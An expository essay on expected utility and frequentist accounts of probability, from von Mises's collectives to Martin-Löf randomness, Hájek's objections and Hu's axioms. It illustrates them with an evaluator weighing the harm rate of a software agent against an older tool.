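# Long-run frequencies and expected utility in the evaluation of changing AI systems

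## What does an expected-utility evaluation of an AI system need?

Expected utility is a measure of how good an option is when its outcome is uncertain. A decision-maker lists the outcomes that the option might have, gives each one a number for how good or bad it would be (its utility), and multiplies that number by the outcome's probability. The sum of the products is the option's expected utility. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₖ and utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₖ, then

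EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₖuₖ

Expected utility theory recommends the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. It goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that money and utility differ. In one of his examples, a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper cannot (*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Economists rarely calculated with expected utility until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used it in their 1944 book on game theory (Mongin, *Expected Utility Theory*, 1997).

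An evaluator deciding whether to deploy an AI system can use the same sum. The outcomes might be a finished task, a wasted hour or a deleted database, and the utilities express how much the evaluator cares about each. The probabilities are harder to obtain. The evaluator usually has a record of how often the system succeeded and failed in tests, but developers retrain and update the system, and users change what they ask of it. The main question is whether frequencies from repeated trials can still supply the probabilities under those conditions.

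Expected utility here always means the evaluator's expected utility. Calculating it does not establish whether the AI system has preferences or maximises anything, since an evaluator could make the same calculation for a spam filter or a bridge.

### A software agent that rarely does harm

A software agent is an AI system that carries out whole tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. One such agent might complete 90% of its tasks, do serious harm at some rate h (for example, by wiping a customer's records), and fail harmlessly the rest of the time.

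| Outcome | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Serious harm | h | −50 | −50h |
| Harmless failure | 0.10 − h | 0 | 0 |

The agent's expected utility per task is therefore 0.90 − 50h. Suppose the alternative is an older tool that completes 60% of the tasks and never does serious harm, so its expected utility per task is 0.60. The agent is worth using only if 0.90 − 50h is more than 0.60, which means h must be below 0.006, or six tasks in a thousand.

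An evaluator who estimates h to be 0.004 gives the agent a score of 0.70 and adopts it. If the true rate is 0.008, the correct score is 0.50 and the older tool was the better choice, so an error of four tasks in a thousand has reversed the decision. Counting four harmless failures in a thousand as successes, by contrast, changes the score by only 0.004.

Short tests are also least reliable for rare outcomes. If every task carries an independent 1-in-100 chance of serious harm, the risk is well over the limit, yet a test of 100 tasks will show no harm about 37% of the time (0.99^100). An evaluator who used the observed frequency of zero as the probability of harm would score the agent at 0.90 instead of the correct 0.40.

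### What the number −50 means

The sizes of the differences between utilities have to be meaningful, not just the order in which they rank the outcomes. Changing the utility of harm from −50 to −5 would leave the ranking the same but raise the break-even rate from 0.006 to 0.06, so the agent could do harm ten times as often and still break even. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a similar example, in which someone decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. With one set of utilities, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. With another set that ranks the outcomes identically, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4.

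Numerical utilities get their meaning from lotteries, which in decision theory are options that yield their possible outcomes with stated probabilities. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested this method in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later took it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with an example of three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

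Likewise, an evaluator who assigns serious harm a utility of −50 is indifferent between a harmless failure for certain and a lottery with 50 chances in 51 of a completed task and one chance in 51 of serious harm. (The lottery's expected utility is 50/51 − 50/51 = 0.) The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so the evaluator could double every utility and add ten without changing any verdict.

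A utility of −50 for the harm does not show that it is fifty times as bad, in a felt or moral sense, as a completed task is good. In the 1950s, economists debated whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities measure intensity of preference. According to Mongin, most came to reject the idea, though John Harsanyi was a prominent exception. If the agent's vendor and its customer both assign the harm −50, it also does not follow that the harm would matter equally to both.

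### The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions

The usual justification for multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results, rather than combining them in some other way, is a theorem that starts from preferences between lotteries. Hu (2009), in *Expected utility theory from the frequentist perspective*, gives a compact version with three conditions.

The ordering condition requires completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that the evaluator can compare any two lotteries, judging either that one is better or that they are equally good. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump. A person who would trade A for B and B for C, and would then pay to swap C for A, ends up where she began with less money, and the cycle can repeat. Completeness is easier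 to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory illustrates the doubt with a comparison that people may not be able to make, between making two more people literate and letting two more people reach sixty. An evaluator may have the same difficulty weighing leaked medical records against hours of saved labour.

Continuity requires that whenever one lottery is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second. This rules out treating an outcome as infinitely bad. If someone would refuse any chance of serious harm, however small, in exchange for a completed task, no probability of harm would make her indifferent between taking the risk and refusing it, and neither −50 nor any other finite utility for the harm describes her preferences.

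Under independence, mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is better. If the evaluator prefers agent A to agent B, she should also prefer a coin toss that assigns the task to agent A on heads and to a person on tails over the same toss with agent B in place of A. Mongin points out that this condition, the most disputed of the three, is not explicit in the 1944 book. Jacob Marschak, and Israel Herstein with John Milnor, gave the theorem its modern form in the early 1950s.

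The theorem is that preferences meet all three conditions exactly when there are utilities such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. The running example shows roughly why. By continuity, the evaluator can replace each harmless failure with its equivalent lottery, a 50/51 chance of success and a 1/51 chance of harm, and by independence the replacement leaves the value of the whole unchanged. The agent and the older tool are then both lotteries between success and harm, and the evaluator prefers the one with the higher chance of success. With h at 0.004, that chance is 0.9941 for the agent and 0.9922 for the older tool. The two chances are equal at h = 0.006, the same break-even point as before.

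The French economist Maurice Allais raised the best-known objection to independence in 1953. He asked people to choose between 100 million francs for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most took the certain sum. He then asked them to choose between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise, and most took the chance of 500 million. The two questions differ only in the outcome of an 89% chance that both options share, which is 100 million in the first question and nothing in the second. Independence implies that a shared part should not affect the choice, so no set of utilities fits both answers. Allais thought that people could have good reasons for choosing this way.

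Evaluators of AI systems may well give extra weight to certainty too. Cutting h from 0.005 to 0.004 raises expected utility by 0.05, and so does cutting it from 0.001 to zero. An evaluator who values the second cut more because it removes the possibility of harm is departing from the independence axiom. She may be right to weigh probabilities this way, but she would still need to know what they are.

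### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given and derives utilities from preferences between lotteries. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone, as Ramsey had done in outline. Fishburn, in a survey of such theories, describes the 1944 theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern as bypassing the issue of subjective probability.

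Hu reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern emphasised the frequency view of probability on page 19 of their book but never built it into their theory, which remains neutral about what a probability is. Their preference for frequencies makes sense because they used probabilities to measure utility, and it would be awkward if the scale varied with the opinions of the person being measured. Hu's paper builds the frequency view into the theory by deriving expected utility from preferences between endless sequences of outcomes.

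The frequency account defines a probability as a share of trials. A trial is one repetition with a recorded outcome, such as one task given to the agent, and the relative frequency of harm is the share of trials so far in which harm occurred. The simplest version of the account equates the probability of harm with that share in a finite set of trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists awkward results of this version. A coin tossed once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and a coin that is never tossed has no probability of heads. Likewise, a new AI model that has not run any tasks has no probability of harm under this version.

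Partly for such reasons, Richard von Mises and others turned to the limiting frequency, the value at which the relative frequency would settle if the trials went on without end. This value doesn't depend on a few tosses, but nobody observes an endless sequence. The probability therefore becomes a claim about what would happen if the trials continued, even though they will stop for most coins and all software.

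The rival account treats a probability as a degree of belief. In the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's version, an evaluator's probability for an event is the price at which she would willingly buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Inconsistent prices expose her to a certain loss. For example, if she would sell a bet on the agent's success for 0.90 and a bet on its failure for 0.05, an opponent can buy both for 0.95 and collect 1 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and prices that obey the laws of probability do not allow one.

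Degrees of belief have the advantage of applying to single events. *On rereading Savage* (2021) argues that because people bet on particular elections, they must have probabilities that are not long-run frequencies. A decision to deploy a particular model next month seems more like an election than a coin toss, because it happens only once.

Coherent degrees of belief can still be bad ones. Suppose one evaluator believes that the agent's harm rate is 0.001 and another believes that it is 0.02. The first gets an expected utility of 0.85 and deploys the agent, and the second gets −0.10 and refuses. Both can be coherent. A natural way to judge whether one of them is wrong is to look at how often the agent does harm. Ramsey, a founder of the belief account, used a similar standard. He asked how strongly a person should expect a yellow toadstool to be unwholesome, and answered that the degree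 of belief should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief may therefore want good frequencies almost as much as von Mises did.

### Independent trials and stationary processes

The earlier calculation about 100 clean tests multiplied 0.99 by itself 100 times, and that step depends on two assumptions. One is that the trials are independent: given the probabilities, the outcome of one task says nothing about the outcome of another. The other is that they are identically distributed, so that each outcome has the same probability on every trial. Statisticians abbreviate the pair to "i.i.d." and a great deal of everyday statistics relies on it. (Those who treat probabilities as degrees of belief often start from a weaker judgement, exchangeability, on which the order of the trials carries no information.)

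Software can violate the assumption that trials are independent or the assumption that their probabilities stay the same. If the agent corrupts a shared file on Monday, Tuesday's tasks may fail because of it. If the developer changes the model on Wednesday, the probabilities of different outcomes on Thursday's tasks may change.

Stationarity is a looser condition than i.i.d. A random process is stationary if its probabilities, including those of whole runs of outcomes, do not depend on when observation starts. Every i.i.d. sequence is stationary, but outcomes in a stationary process can depend on each other. For example, an agent's harms may come in clusters because an occasional server fault affects many tasks in a row. The process can still be stationary if faults are equally likely every month. A hundred tasks from such an agent contain less information than a hundred independent ones,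 since they may all fall between two faults.

Non-stationarity is any change over time in the probabilities or frequencies of the outcomes. Suppose an agent does serious harm 3 times in its first 1,000 tasks and, after the developer updates it, 9 times in the next 1,000. The overall frequency is 12 in 2,000, or 0.006, exactly the break-even rate. If the frequencies in each half are accurate and the success rate has stayed at 90%, the old version was worth 0.75 and the new one is worth 0.45, so the pooled figure of 0.60 is wrong for both. An evaluator who knows about the update can discard the first thousand tasks, but that leaves only half of the evidence, and the next update may arrive before anyone has counted another thousand.

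## When does a sequence of outcomes define a probability?

Pooling two thousand tasks from an old and a new version of an agent gave a harm rate of 0.006. This was the correct relative frequency for the pooled tasks, but the wrong probability for both versions. Anyone who equates probabilities with frequencies therefore has to say which sequences of trials define a probability. Richard von Mises gave an answer in a 1919 paper and a 1928 book. He regarded probability theory as a science of repetitive events, much as geometry is a science of space, and called the sequences it studies collectives.

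### Von Mises's two axioms

Write 1 for a trial on which an agent fails and 0 for a trial on which it succeeds, and let s_N be the number of ones in the first N trials. Bienvenu and Shen (2018), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, state von Mises's axioms for this two-outcome case. The first axiom is that the relative frequency has a limit:

s_N / N → p as N → ∞

The second axiom is that selection rules leave the limit unchanged. If a rule picks out infinitely many trials, and t_M is the number of ones among the first M of those, then

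t_M / M → p as M → ∞

with the same p as before. A selection rule may use a trial's position and the outcomes of earlier trials, but never the outcome of the trial itself. "Take the trials whose numbers are prime" is admissible, and so is "take each trial that follows a failure". "Take the failures" is not.

The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … shows why von Mises needed the second axiom. Its limiting frequency is one half, but the rule "take every second trial" selects 1, 1, 1, …, where the frequency is 1. An agent might fail in this pattern because tasks alternate between two servers, one of which is broken. A customer whose tasks always went to the broken server would see only failures, and "one half" would describe her risk poorly.

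Calculation also requires the second axiom. Von Mises thought probability theory should work out the frequencies in new sequences made from old ones. One of his examples was cutting a sequence into groups of three and replacing each group with its majority. An evaluator does something similar when she runs an agent three times on a yes-or-no question and takes the majority answer. Suppose the agent fails on a third of its trials (p = 1/3). If the failures follow the repeating pattern 0, 0, 1, the majority is never wrong. If the pattern is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the majority is wrong a third of the time. In a collective, the majority is wrong with frequency 3p² − 2p³, which is 7/27, or about 26%.

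That formula needs only five selection rules. The first trials of the groups fail with frequency p, and so do the second trials, whether the first failed or succeeded. The first two trials therefore both fail in a share p² of the groups. The third trial matters only when exactly one of the first two failed, which can happen in two ways, and it fails with frequency p in either case. Each case adds p²(1 − p), so the total is p² + 2p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

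Von Mises's evidence that collectives exist came from casinos. A selection rule is a system for deciding when to bet. If some rule picked out tosses of a fair coin that landed heads more than half the time, a player could win steadily by betting on heads at even odds on those tosses alone. Thousands of people have invented systems for beating the casino, and all of them have failed in the long run. Von Mises called the principle that no such system works the principle of the excluded gambling system, and the second axiom is his mathematical statement of it.

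### Wald, Church and the choice of rules

The axioms do not specify which selection rules are admissible, and if every rule is, no sequence with a limiting frequency strictly between 0 and 1 is a collective. Formally, a selection rule is any function from earlier outcomes to "take" or "skip". For any such sequence, let S be the set of positions at which it has a one. The rule "take the trials whose positions are in S" depends only on position, so it meets the definition even though nobody could write S down without knowing the outcomes, and it selects only ones.

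In the 1930s the mathematician Abraham Wald showed that the contradiction disappears when the set of rules is countable, meaning that the rules can be listed as first, second, third and so on. For any such list, and any p between 0 and 1, there are as many sequences that satisfy both axioms as there are real numbers. The modern proof uses repeated tosses of a coin that lands 1 with probability p. A selection rule cannot use the result of a toss to decide whether to select it, so the selected tosses behave like all the others, and the frequency of 1s among them tends to p except on a set of sequences with probability zero. Countably many sets of probability zero still have probability zero when combined, so for almost every sequence the frequency tends to p under every rule on the list.

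Someone who hopes to define probability by means of collectives can hardly begin with a coin that already has one. Wald's own proof avoids the difficulty by building the sequence directly. Take p to be one half and the single rule "take each trial that follows a 1". Wald's method is to make the selected trials read 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and the unselected trials read 0, 1, 0, 1, … as well. The first trial follows nothing, so it is unselected and gets a 0. The second follows a 0, so it is also unselected and gets a 1. The third follows a 1, so it is the first selected trial and gets a 0. Continuing in this way produces

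0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …

The frequency is one half both in the whole sequence and among the selected trials. With n rules, there are 2ⁿ such subsequences to fill, one for each combination of rules that would select the next trial. If the list of rules is infinite, Wald's method adds them one at a time, each only when the sequence is long enough that the new rule won't disturb the frequencies.

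The sequence above passes the selection rule it was made for but fails others that are just as simple. For example, the rule "take each trial that comes two places after a 1" selects only zeros. Wald proved that von Mises's axioms are consistent for any countable list of selection rules, but his theorem gives no basis for choosing the list.

The American logician Alonzo Church proposed one in 1940. He allowed exactly the computable rules, those for which some program can read the outcomes so far and always return a yes or a no. Every program is a finite text, so there are only countably many computable rules, and Wald's theorem guarantees that collectives exist. Applying two computable rules in succession is equivalent to applying a single one, so a subsequence selected from a collective is again a collective. Church's definition also excludes the rule based on S, because no program can compute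 the positions of the ones in a collective.

No program can generate a collective in Church's sense, because a second program could compute each outcome in advance and select only the 1s. Most software gets its "random" numbers from a deterministic procedure. An AI system that used such numbers to choose its words, on tasks also generated by a program, would therefore never produce a collective, although its users might find no pattern.

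### Ville's sequence

The French mathematician Jean Ville had objected a year earlier that von Mises's axioms are too weak. He showed that for any countable set of selection rules, there is a sequence that passes all of them with a limiting frequency of one half but never has more ones than zeros at any point. With a fair coin, ones and zeros would each take the lead again and again. The sequence made for Wald's method above is a small example of Ville's result, since the number of ones repeatedly equals the number of zeros but never exceeds it. Bienvenu and Shen point out that Wald's construction always has this side effect, because each subsequence begins with a 0 and alternates.

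An agent with such a record would have a long-run failure rate of one half, but its observed rate would be at or below one half after any number of tasks, so a test that started with the first task could never overstate the failure rate. The limit would still be correct, and so would the agent's long-run average utility per task. Ville's example is therefore a stronger objection to von Mises's account of randomness than to his use of limits as probabilities.

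Selection rules miss the pattern because they only detect winnings that grow in proportion to the number of bets. Ville proposed a stricter test. A gambler starts with one dollar and may stake any part of her money on the next outcome at even odds, but she may not go into debt. If m(x) is her capital after a string of outcomes x, fair odds require that

m(x) = [m(x0) + m(x1)] / 2

where x0 and x1 are the string x followed by a 0 or a 1. Ville called such a strategy a martingale, and it wins against a sequence if the capital grows without bound. Suppose that the zeros in a sequence never fall behind and that their lead slowly grows without end. A gambler who bets the same small sum on 0 every time will never run out of money, and her capital will grow with the lead, even though her average winnings per bet shrink towards nothing. If the lead instead keeps returning to some lowest value, she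 can wait for those moments and bet on 0 without risk. Ville required that no martingale from a countable family should win.

Other mathematicians were slow to see the point. William Feller, who later wrote a standard textbook on probability, said in a review that Ville had changed the definition for inexplicable reasons. Bienvenu and Shen allow that the example can count as a failure of von Mises's approach, but they also offer a milder reading, in which his axioms are meant to capture only the properties of random sequences that a definition of probability needs. The milder reading suits an evaluator, who wants a number to multiply by a utility.

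### Martin-Löf's definition

In 1966 the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined a random sequence as one that obeys the laws of probability, where a law is any property that holds with probability 1. This raises the old difficulty again, because no sequence obeys every such law. Each infinite sequence of coin tosses has probability zero, so "being different from this sequence" is a law, and the sequence itself breaks it.

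Martin-Löf's solution resembles Church's. He counted only the laws for which a program, given any ε > 0, can list opening strings of outcomes such that every exception to the law begins with one of them and their total probability is at most ε. For example, the program can cover the sequences with a 1 on every second trial. A fair coin gives a 1 on the first k of those trials with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the program can choose k large enough to make this smaller than ε. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … is therefore not random. Ville's one-sided sequences are not random either. Martin-Löf also proved that one of these sets of exceptions contains all the others, so a single universal test is enough. A sequence of fair coin tosses passes it with probability 1.

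Martin-Löf's definition of a random sequence extends to biased coins and dice. Tadaki (2016), in *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness*, argues that the version for independent trials with constant probabilities can count as exactly the collective that von Mises wanted. Tadaki uses it to describe what a probability amounts to in practice, without changing the standard mathematics of probability. But Martin-Löf's definition starts with a probability distribution and uses it to decide which sequences are random, whereas von Mises wanted to start with the sequence and obtain the distribution from it. Someone who doubts that probabilities can be explained in other terms will therefore find the definition less helpful than it looks.

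Mathematicians continued to disagree about the choice of tests after 1966. The German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr thought that Martin-Löf's definition ruled out too many sequences and proposed a weaker one. Tadaki names half a dozen competing notions of randomness, with Martin-Löf's as the central one. All of them concern infinite sequences, so they place no limits on a finite record. A random sequence is still random after someone adds a million failures to the front of it. Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its standard axioms in 1933, had long held that limiting frequencies do nothing to justify applying the theory, because in practice the number of trials is always finite.

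### Choosing the rules for the problem

Von Mises left the choice of rules to the person with the problem and, according to Tadaki, saw no canonical choice. After Wald's theorem, he argued that she can consider all the rules she wants to use, together with their combinations. She may not know them in advance, but it is reasonable to assume that there are at most countably many, so a suitable collective exists.

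In his 1919 paper, von Mises remarked that the fifth decimal digits in a table of logarithms, for the numbers from 1 to 10,000, look roughly like a collective. A program can calculate all of those digits, so they fail Church's test. Bienvenu and Shen are wary of reading much into one isolated comment, but the remark makes sense if only fairly simple rules matter. Kolmogorov had a similar idea in 1963. He observed that in a large finite population, a frequency may be almost the same in every large subpopulation that a sufficiently simple rule selects, and that there cannot be very many simple rules.

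Rabanus Derr and Robert Williamson revived von Mises's position in *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* (2022). They treat randomness as statistical independence from a chosen set of selection rules and argue that it depends on that choice, so no data are random for every purpose. In machine learning, the rules can use a case's recorded features, such as the group a person belongs to, as well as its place in a sequence.

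An evaluator can choose rules by asking which ones she could act on. Suppose the agent from the earlier example does serious harm on 0.5% of its tasks, which makes it worth 0.65 per task, compared with 0.60 for the older tool. Suppose also that a fifth of the tasks involve databases, and that it does serious harm on 2.1% of those and 0.1% of the rest, with the same completion rate on both.

| Tasks | Share of tasks | Harm rate | Agent's expected utility | Older tool's expected utility |
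|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 0.2 | 0.021 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| Other tasks | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| All tasks | 1 | 0.005 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The rule "take the database tasks" changes the frequency of harm, and the evaluator can use it. If she sends those tasks to the older tool and the others to the agent, the average rises from 0.65 to 0.80. A rule that nobody could apply before the outcome, such as the one based on S, could never improve a decision this way, so she loses nothing by leaving it out.

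When choosing the rules, the evaluator may leave out an important one. If she never thinks to separate database tasks from others, she will treat 0.005 as the probability of harm for every task, and a new customer with only database tasks will have four times as many accidents as she expects. Someone who claims that a sequence is random without qualification runs the same risk, but listing the rules at least lets a critic check whether one is missing.

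### Are stable frequencies enough?

The philosopher of physics Louis Vervoort would drop the second axiom. In *A unified interpretation of probability*, Vervoort (2026) keeps von Mises's idea that probabilities are stable frequencies but calls selection rules "superfluous" for defining randomness. He mainly argues that stable frequencies imply Kolmogorov's axioms on their own, as the philosopher Donald Gillies proved. When the list of possible outcomes is finite, the shares of trials with each outcome are never negative and add up to 1, and the share with either of two incompatible outcomes is the sum of their separate shares. The limits of those shares have the same properties, so they satisfy the axioms.

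Vervoort's definition also doesn't require infinitely many trials. It says that an outcome has probability P, within a precision δ, if its relative frequency stays between P − δ and P + δ once experimenters have repeated the trial often enough under the same conditions. Typically, δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials.

Much depends on what "under the same conditions" covers. For the throw of a die, Vervoort includes the die, the hand that throws it and the table where it lands. He also describes experiments in which oil droplets bounce across a vibrating film. The frequency with which a droplet passes through a given region is stable only for narrow ranges of the vibration, the droplet's size and several other quantities, and a tiny change can produce different frequencies or no stable frequency. When a frequency shifts, he thinks scientists should look for a change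 in the conditions, as they would if a magnetometer that had always read 0.5 tesla began to read 0.7. If nobody can identify conditions that keep the frequency stable, he calls the observed ratio a "quasi-probability".

Gillies's result does not show that selection rules are unnecessary, because Kolmogorov's axioms do not make successive trials independent. If 1 marks a failure, the repeating patterns 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 both satisfy the axioms with a failure rate of one third. But a majority vote over three successive trials never fails with the first pattern and fails a third of the time with the second. Vervoort could exclude both patterns, since he requires "genuinely" random events to be unpredictable as well as stable, but he would then have to explain what counts as a prediction. Finding a selection rule that changes the frequency is a clear case of successful prediction,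 so his unpredictability condition seems to be a vaguer version of the requirement he removed.

Stable frequencies are enough if an evaluator will give an agent a whole stream of tasks, one run each, and cares only about the average result. If she plans to divide the tasks between systems or combine several runs, the frequencies must also stay the same under the relevant selection rules.

### Hájek's objections to infinite sequences

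In *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism* (2009), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues against the view that a probability is the limiting frequency that an infinite sequence of cases would have. He thinks that no refinement of the sequences will make this definition work, and he concludes that the prospects for frequentism are dim.

Perhaps Hájek's most serious argument is that nothing determines what the infinite sequence would be like. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, quotes Hájek's example of a coin that is tossed only once and lands heads. If one person insists that a second toss would have landed heads and another insists on tails, Hájek says that neither is right, because there is no fact about how a chancy device would have landed. The same applies to all later tosses, and so to their limiting frequency; a fair coin could even land heads forever.

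De Finetti had made a related objection to von Mises's comparison of limiting frequencies to the idealisations of physics. He argued that a physical theory predicts exactly what would happen in ideal conditions, with errors arising because real conditions differ, whereas probability theory allows every possible frequency even in the ideal case.

Hájek also objects that the definition makes ordinary probabilities depend on very strange worlds. An endless run of tosses would need a coin and a tosser that last forever, or tosses that take less and less time.

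A third argument is that the limiting frequency depends on the order of the trials. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … contains infinitely many zeros and infinitely many ones, so the same trials can be rearranged as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, … without losing any. This lowers the limiting frequency of ones from one half to one third. Other rearrangements give any value from 0 to 1, or no limit. If the probability belongs to the trials themselves, it is hard to see why their order should matter.

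The argument from order seems to me the least damaging in practice.

If no trial moves more than k places, reordering changes the count of ones in the first N trials by at most k, and so changes their frequency by at most k/N, which goes to zero as N grows. Sorting an agent's log by finishing time instead of starting time therefore does not change the limit, provided that no task is overtaken by more than some fixed number of others. Changing the limiting frequency of ones from one half to one third requires bringing zeros forward from further and further ahead in the sequence. Hubert replies that physics supplies a natural order anyway, the order in time, and that observers in relative motion will agree on it for the tosses of a single coin.

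Hubert's answer to the other two arguments uses the idea of typicality. A kind of behaviour is typical if almost all of the possible initial conditions lead to it. Ludwig Boltzmann explained in this way why broken glass stays broken: the laws of mechanics permit the pieces to reassemble, but only from a minute proportion of their possible states. Hubert treats coin tosses as deterministic, so that the initial state x of the universe fixes the result Xₖ(x) of every toss, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails. He then uses a measure λ of the size of sets of initial states. For N uncorrelated tosses of a fair coin,

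λ( |(X₁ + … + X_N)/N − 1/2| < ε ) > 1 − 1/(ε²N)

With 10,000 tosses and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.96, so at least 96% of initial states, by this measure, give between 45% and 55% tails. This proportion approaches 100% as N grows. (John Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads.) For Hubert, the probability of an outcome is the limit that its frequency typically approaches.

On this account there is a fact about the second toss, because physics determines it. An endless run of heads is still possible but atypical. Hubert admits that the strange worlds may be further from reality than the idealisations in most scientific models, but he thinks that laws of nature can still determine what would happen in them.

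Hubert answers the objection that λ is a probability under another name by saying that it only has to separate nearly all states from hardly any, and that a difference between one half and three quarters means nothing. This makes the assumption weaker, but he still needs a reason to disregard the small sets. He also accepts that people can rarely use physics to predict complex systems precisely and may have to rely on past observations. Typicality might therefore explain an agent's harm rate, but an evaluator could not realistically derive that rate from the initial state of the universe and would still have to count observed harms to estimate it.

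Steeger (2024) gives a more modest defence in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*. He distinguishes an idealisation, which is a separate model that resembles its target, from an approximation, which is an inexact description of the target itself. He says Hájek's arguments are excellent reasons against using infinite sequences as idealisations, but no reason against using limits as approximations. An evaluator could then say that a harm rate of 0.004 roughly describes a long but finite run of tasks, without supposing that an endless run exists in some other world.

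This defence has to avoid Hájek's earlier objections to defining probabilities as finite frequencies. One is that a finite frequency is a ratio of whole numbers, so it cannot equal an irrational probability. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* quotes his slogan, "Finite frequentism: good methodology, bad analysis". Good methodology may be enough for someone deciding whether to use an agent, because the difference between an irrational harm rate and a nearby fraction will never change her decision.

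Even so, the evaluator needs one more assumption to get from a record to a probability. Mathematically, the frequency is close to the probability in most long runs, and she has to assume that hers is one of them. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace this step to Cournot's principle, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot. In its strong form, the principle is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen on a particular trial. In its weak form, it is only that such events are rare over many trials, which would leave the evaluator unsure about her one record.

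The French mathematician Émile Borel suggested that people can neglect a probability of one in a million at the human scale. If an agent's harm rate is exactly 0.006, the break-even rate in the earlier example, and its tasks are independent, the chance of a clean record falls below one in a million only after 2,296 tasks. Kolmogorov added the condition that inferring a particular case from what usually happens is reasonable only if there is some reason to think that the case has no special features. A clean record that a developer picked out from twenty test runs would not meet this condition.

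## Can expected utility be derived from frequencies alone?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem justifies expected utility for lotteries, whose probabilities are given. Hu proved a corresponding theorem for infinite sequences of outcomes, so limiting frequencies can replace the probabilities. Frequencies alone are not enough, because the theorem also assumes three conditions on the evaluator's preferences, one of which requires her to ignore any finite number of catastrophes.

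### Mixing two sequences

Hu starts with a finite list of outcomes and considers every infinite sequence in which each outcome has a limiting frequency. He calls these sequences collectives but drops von Mises's second axiom, so even the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … qualifies.

To state an independence condition for sequences, Hu needs a way of mixing two of them, s and t, without a coin that already has a probability. His shuffle operator uses a third sequence, m, made of zeros and ones. For each 0 in m it takes the next unused outcome from s, and for each 1 it takes the next unused outcome from t. If m begins 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, the result begins

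s₁, t₁, s₂, s₃, t₂, t₃, t₄, s₄

This resembles riffling two packs of cards together, which keeps the cards from each pack in their original order. In Hu's example, s is x, y, x, y, …, t is y, x, y, x, …, and m is 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so the shuffled sequence is x, y, y, x, x, y, y, x, ….

The frequencies combine as the probabilities in a compound lottery would. Suppose that the first N places of m contain N₀ zeros and N₁ ones. The first N places of the shuffle then contain the first N₀ outcomes of s and the first N₁ outcomes of t, so

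share of x in the shuffle = (N₀/N) × (share of x in the first N₀ of s) + (N₁/N) × (share of x in the first N₁ of t)

As N grows, this tends to ap + (1 − a)q, where a is the limiting frequency of zeros in m, and p and q are the limiting frequencies of x in s and t. In Hu's example, a, p and q are all one half, and so is the frequency of x in the result.

### The three axioms

The notation s ⊘ₘ t means the shuffle of s and t by m. Hu's axioms correspond one by one to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. In the table, p, q and r are lotteries, s, t and w are sequences with limiting frequencies, and m and n are mixing sequences.

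| Condition | For lotteries | For sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | EU1: preferences are complete and transitive | A1: preferences are complete and transitive |
| Continuity | EU2: if q is better than p and worse than r, then q is exactly as good as ap + (1 − a)r for some a | A2: if t is better than s and worse than w, then t is exactly as good as s ⊘ₘ w for some m in which zeros have a limiting frequency |
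| Independence | EU3: for any a above 0, aq + (1 − a)r is at least as good as ap + (1 − a)r exactly when q is at least as good as p | A3: for any m and n in which zeros have the same limiting frequency a above 0, t ⊘ₙ w is at least as good as s ⊘ₘ w exactly when t is at least as good as s |

Hu's theorem is that preferences satisfy A1–A3 exactly when there is a utility u for each outcome such that the better sequence is always the one with the higher long-run average utility:

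lim (1/N)[u(s₁) + u(s₂) + … + u(s_N)] as N → ∞

The long-run average utility per trial equals expected utility. Over the first N trials, each outcome contributes its utility uᵢ times its relative frequency to the average. As N grows, that frequency tends to pᵢ, so the average tends to p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₖuₖ.

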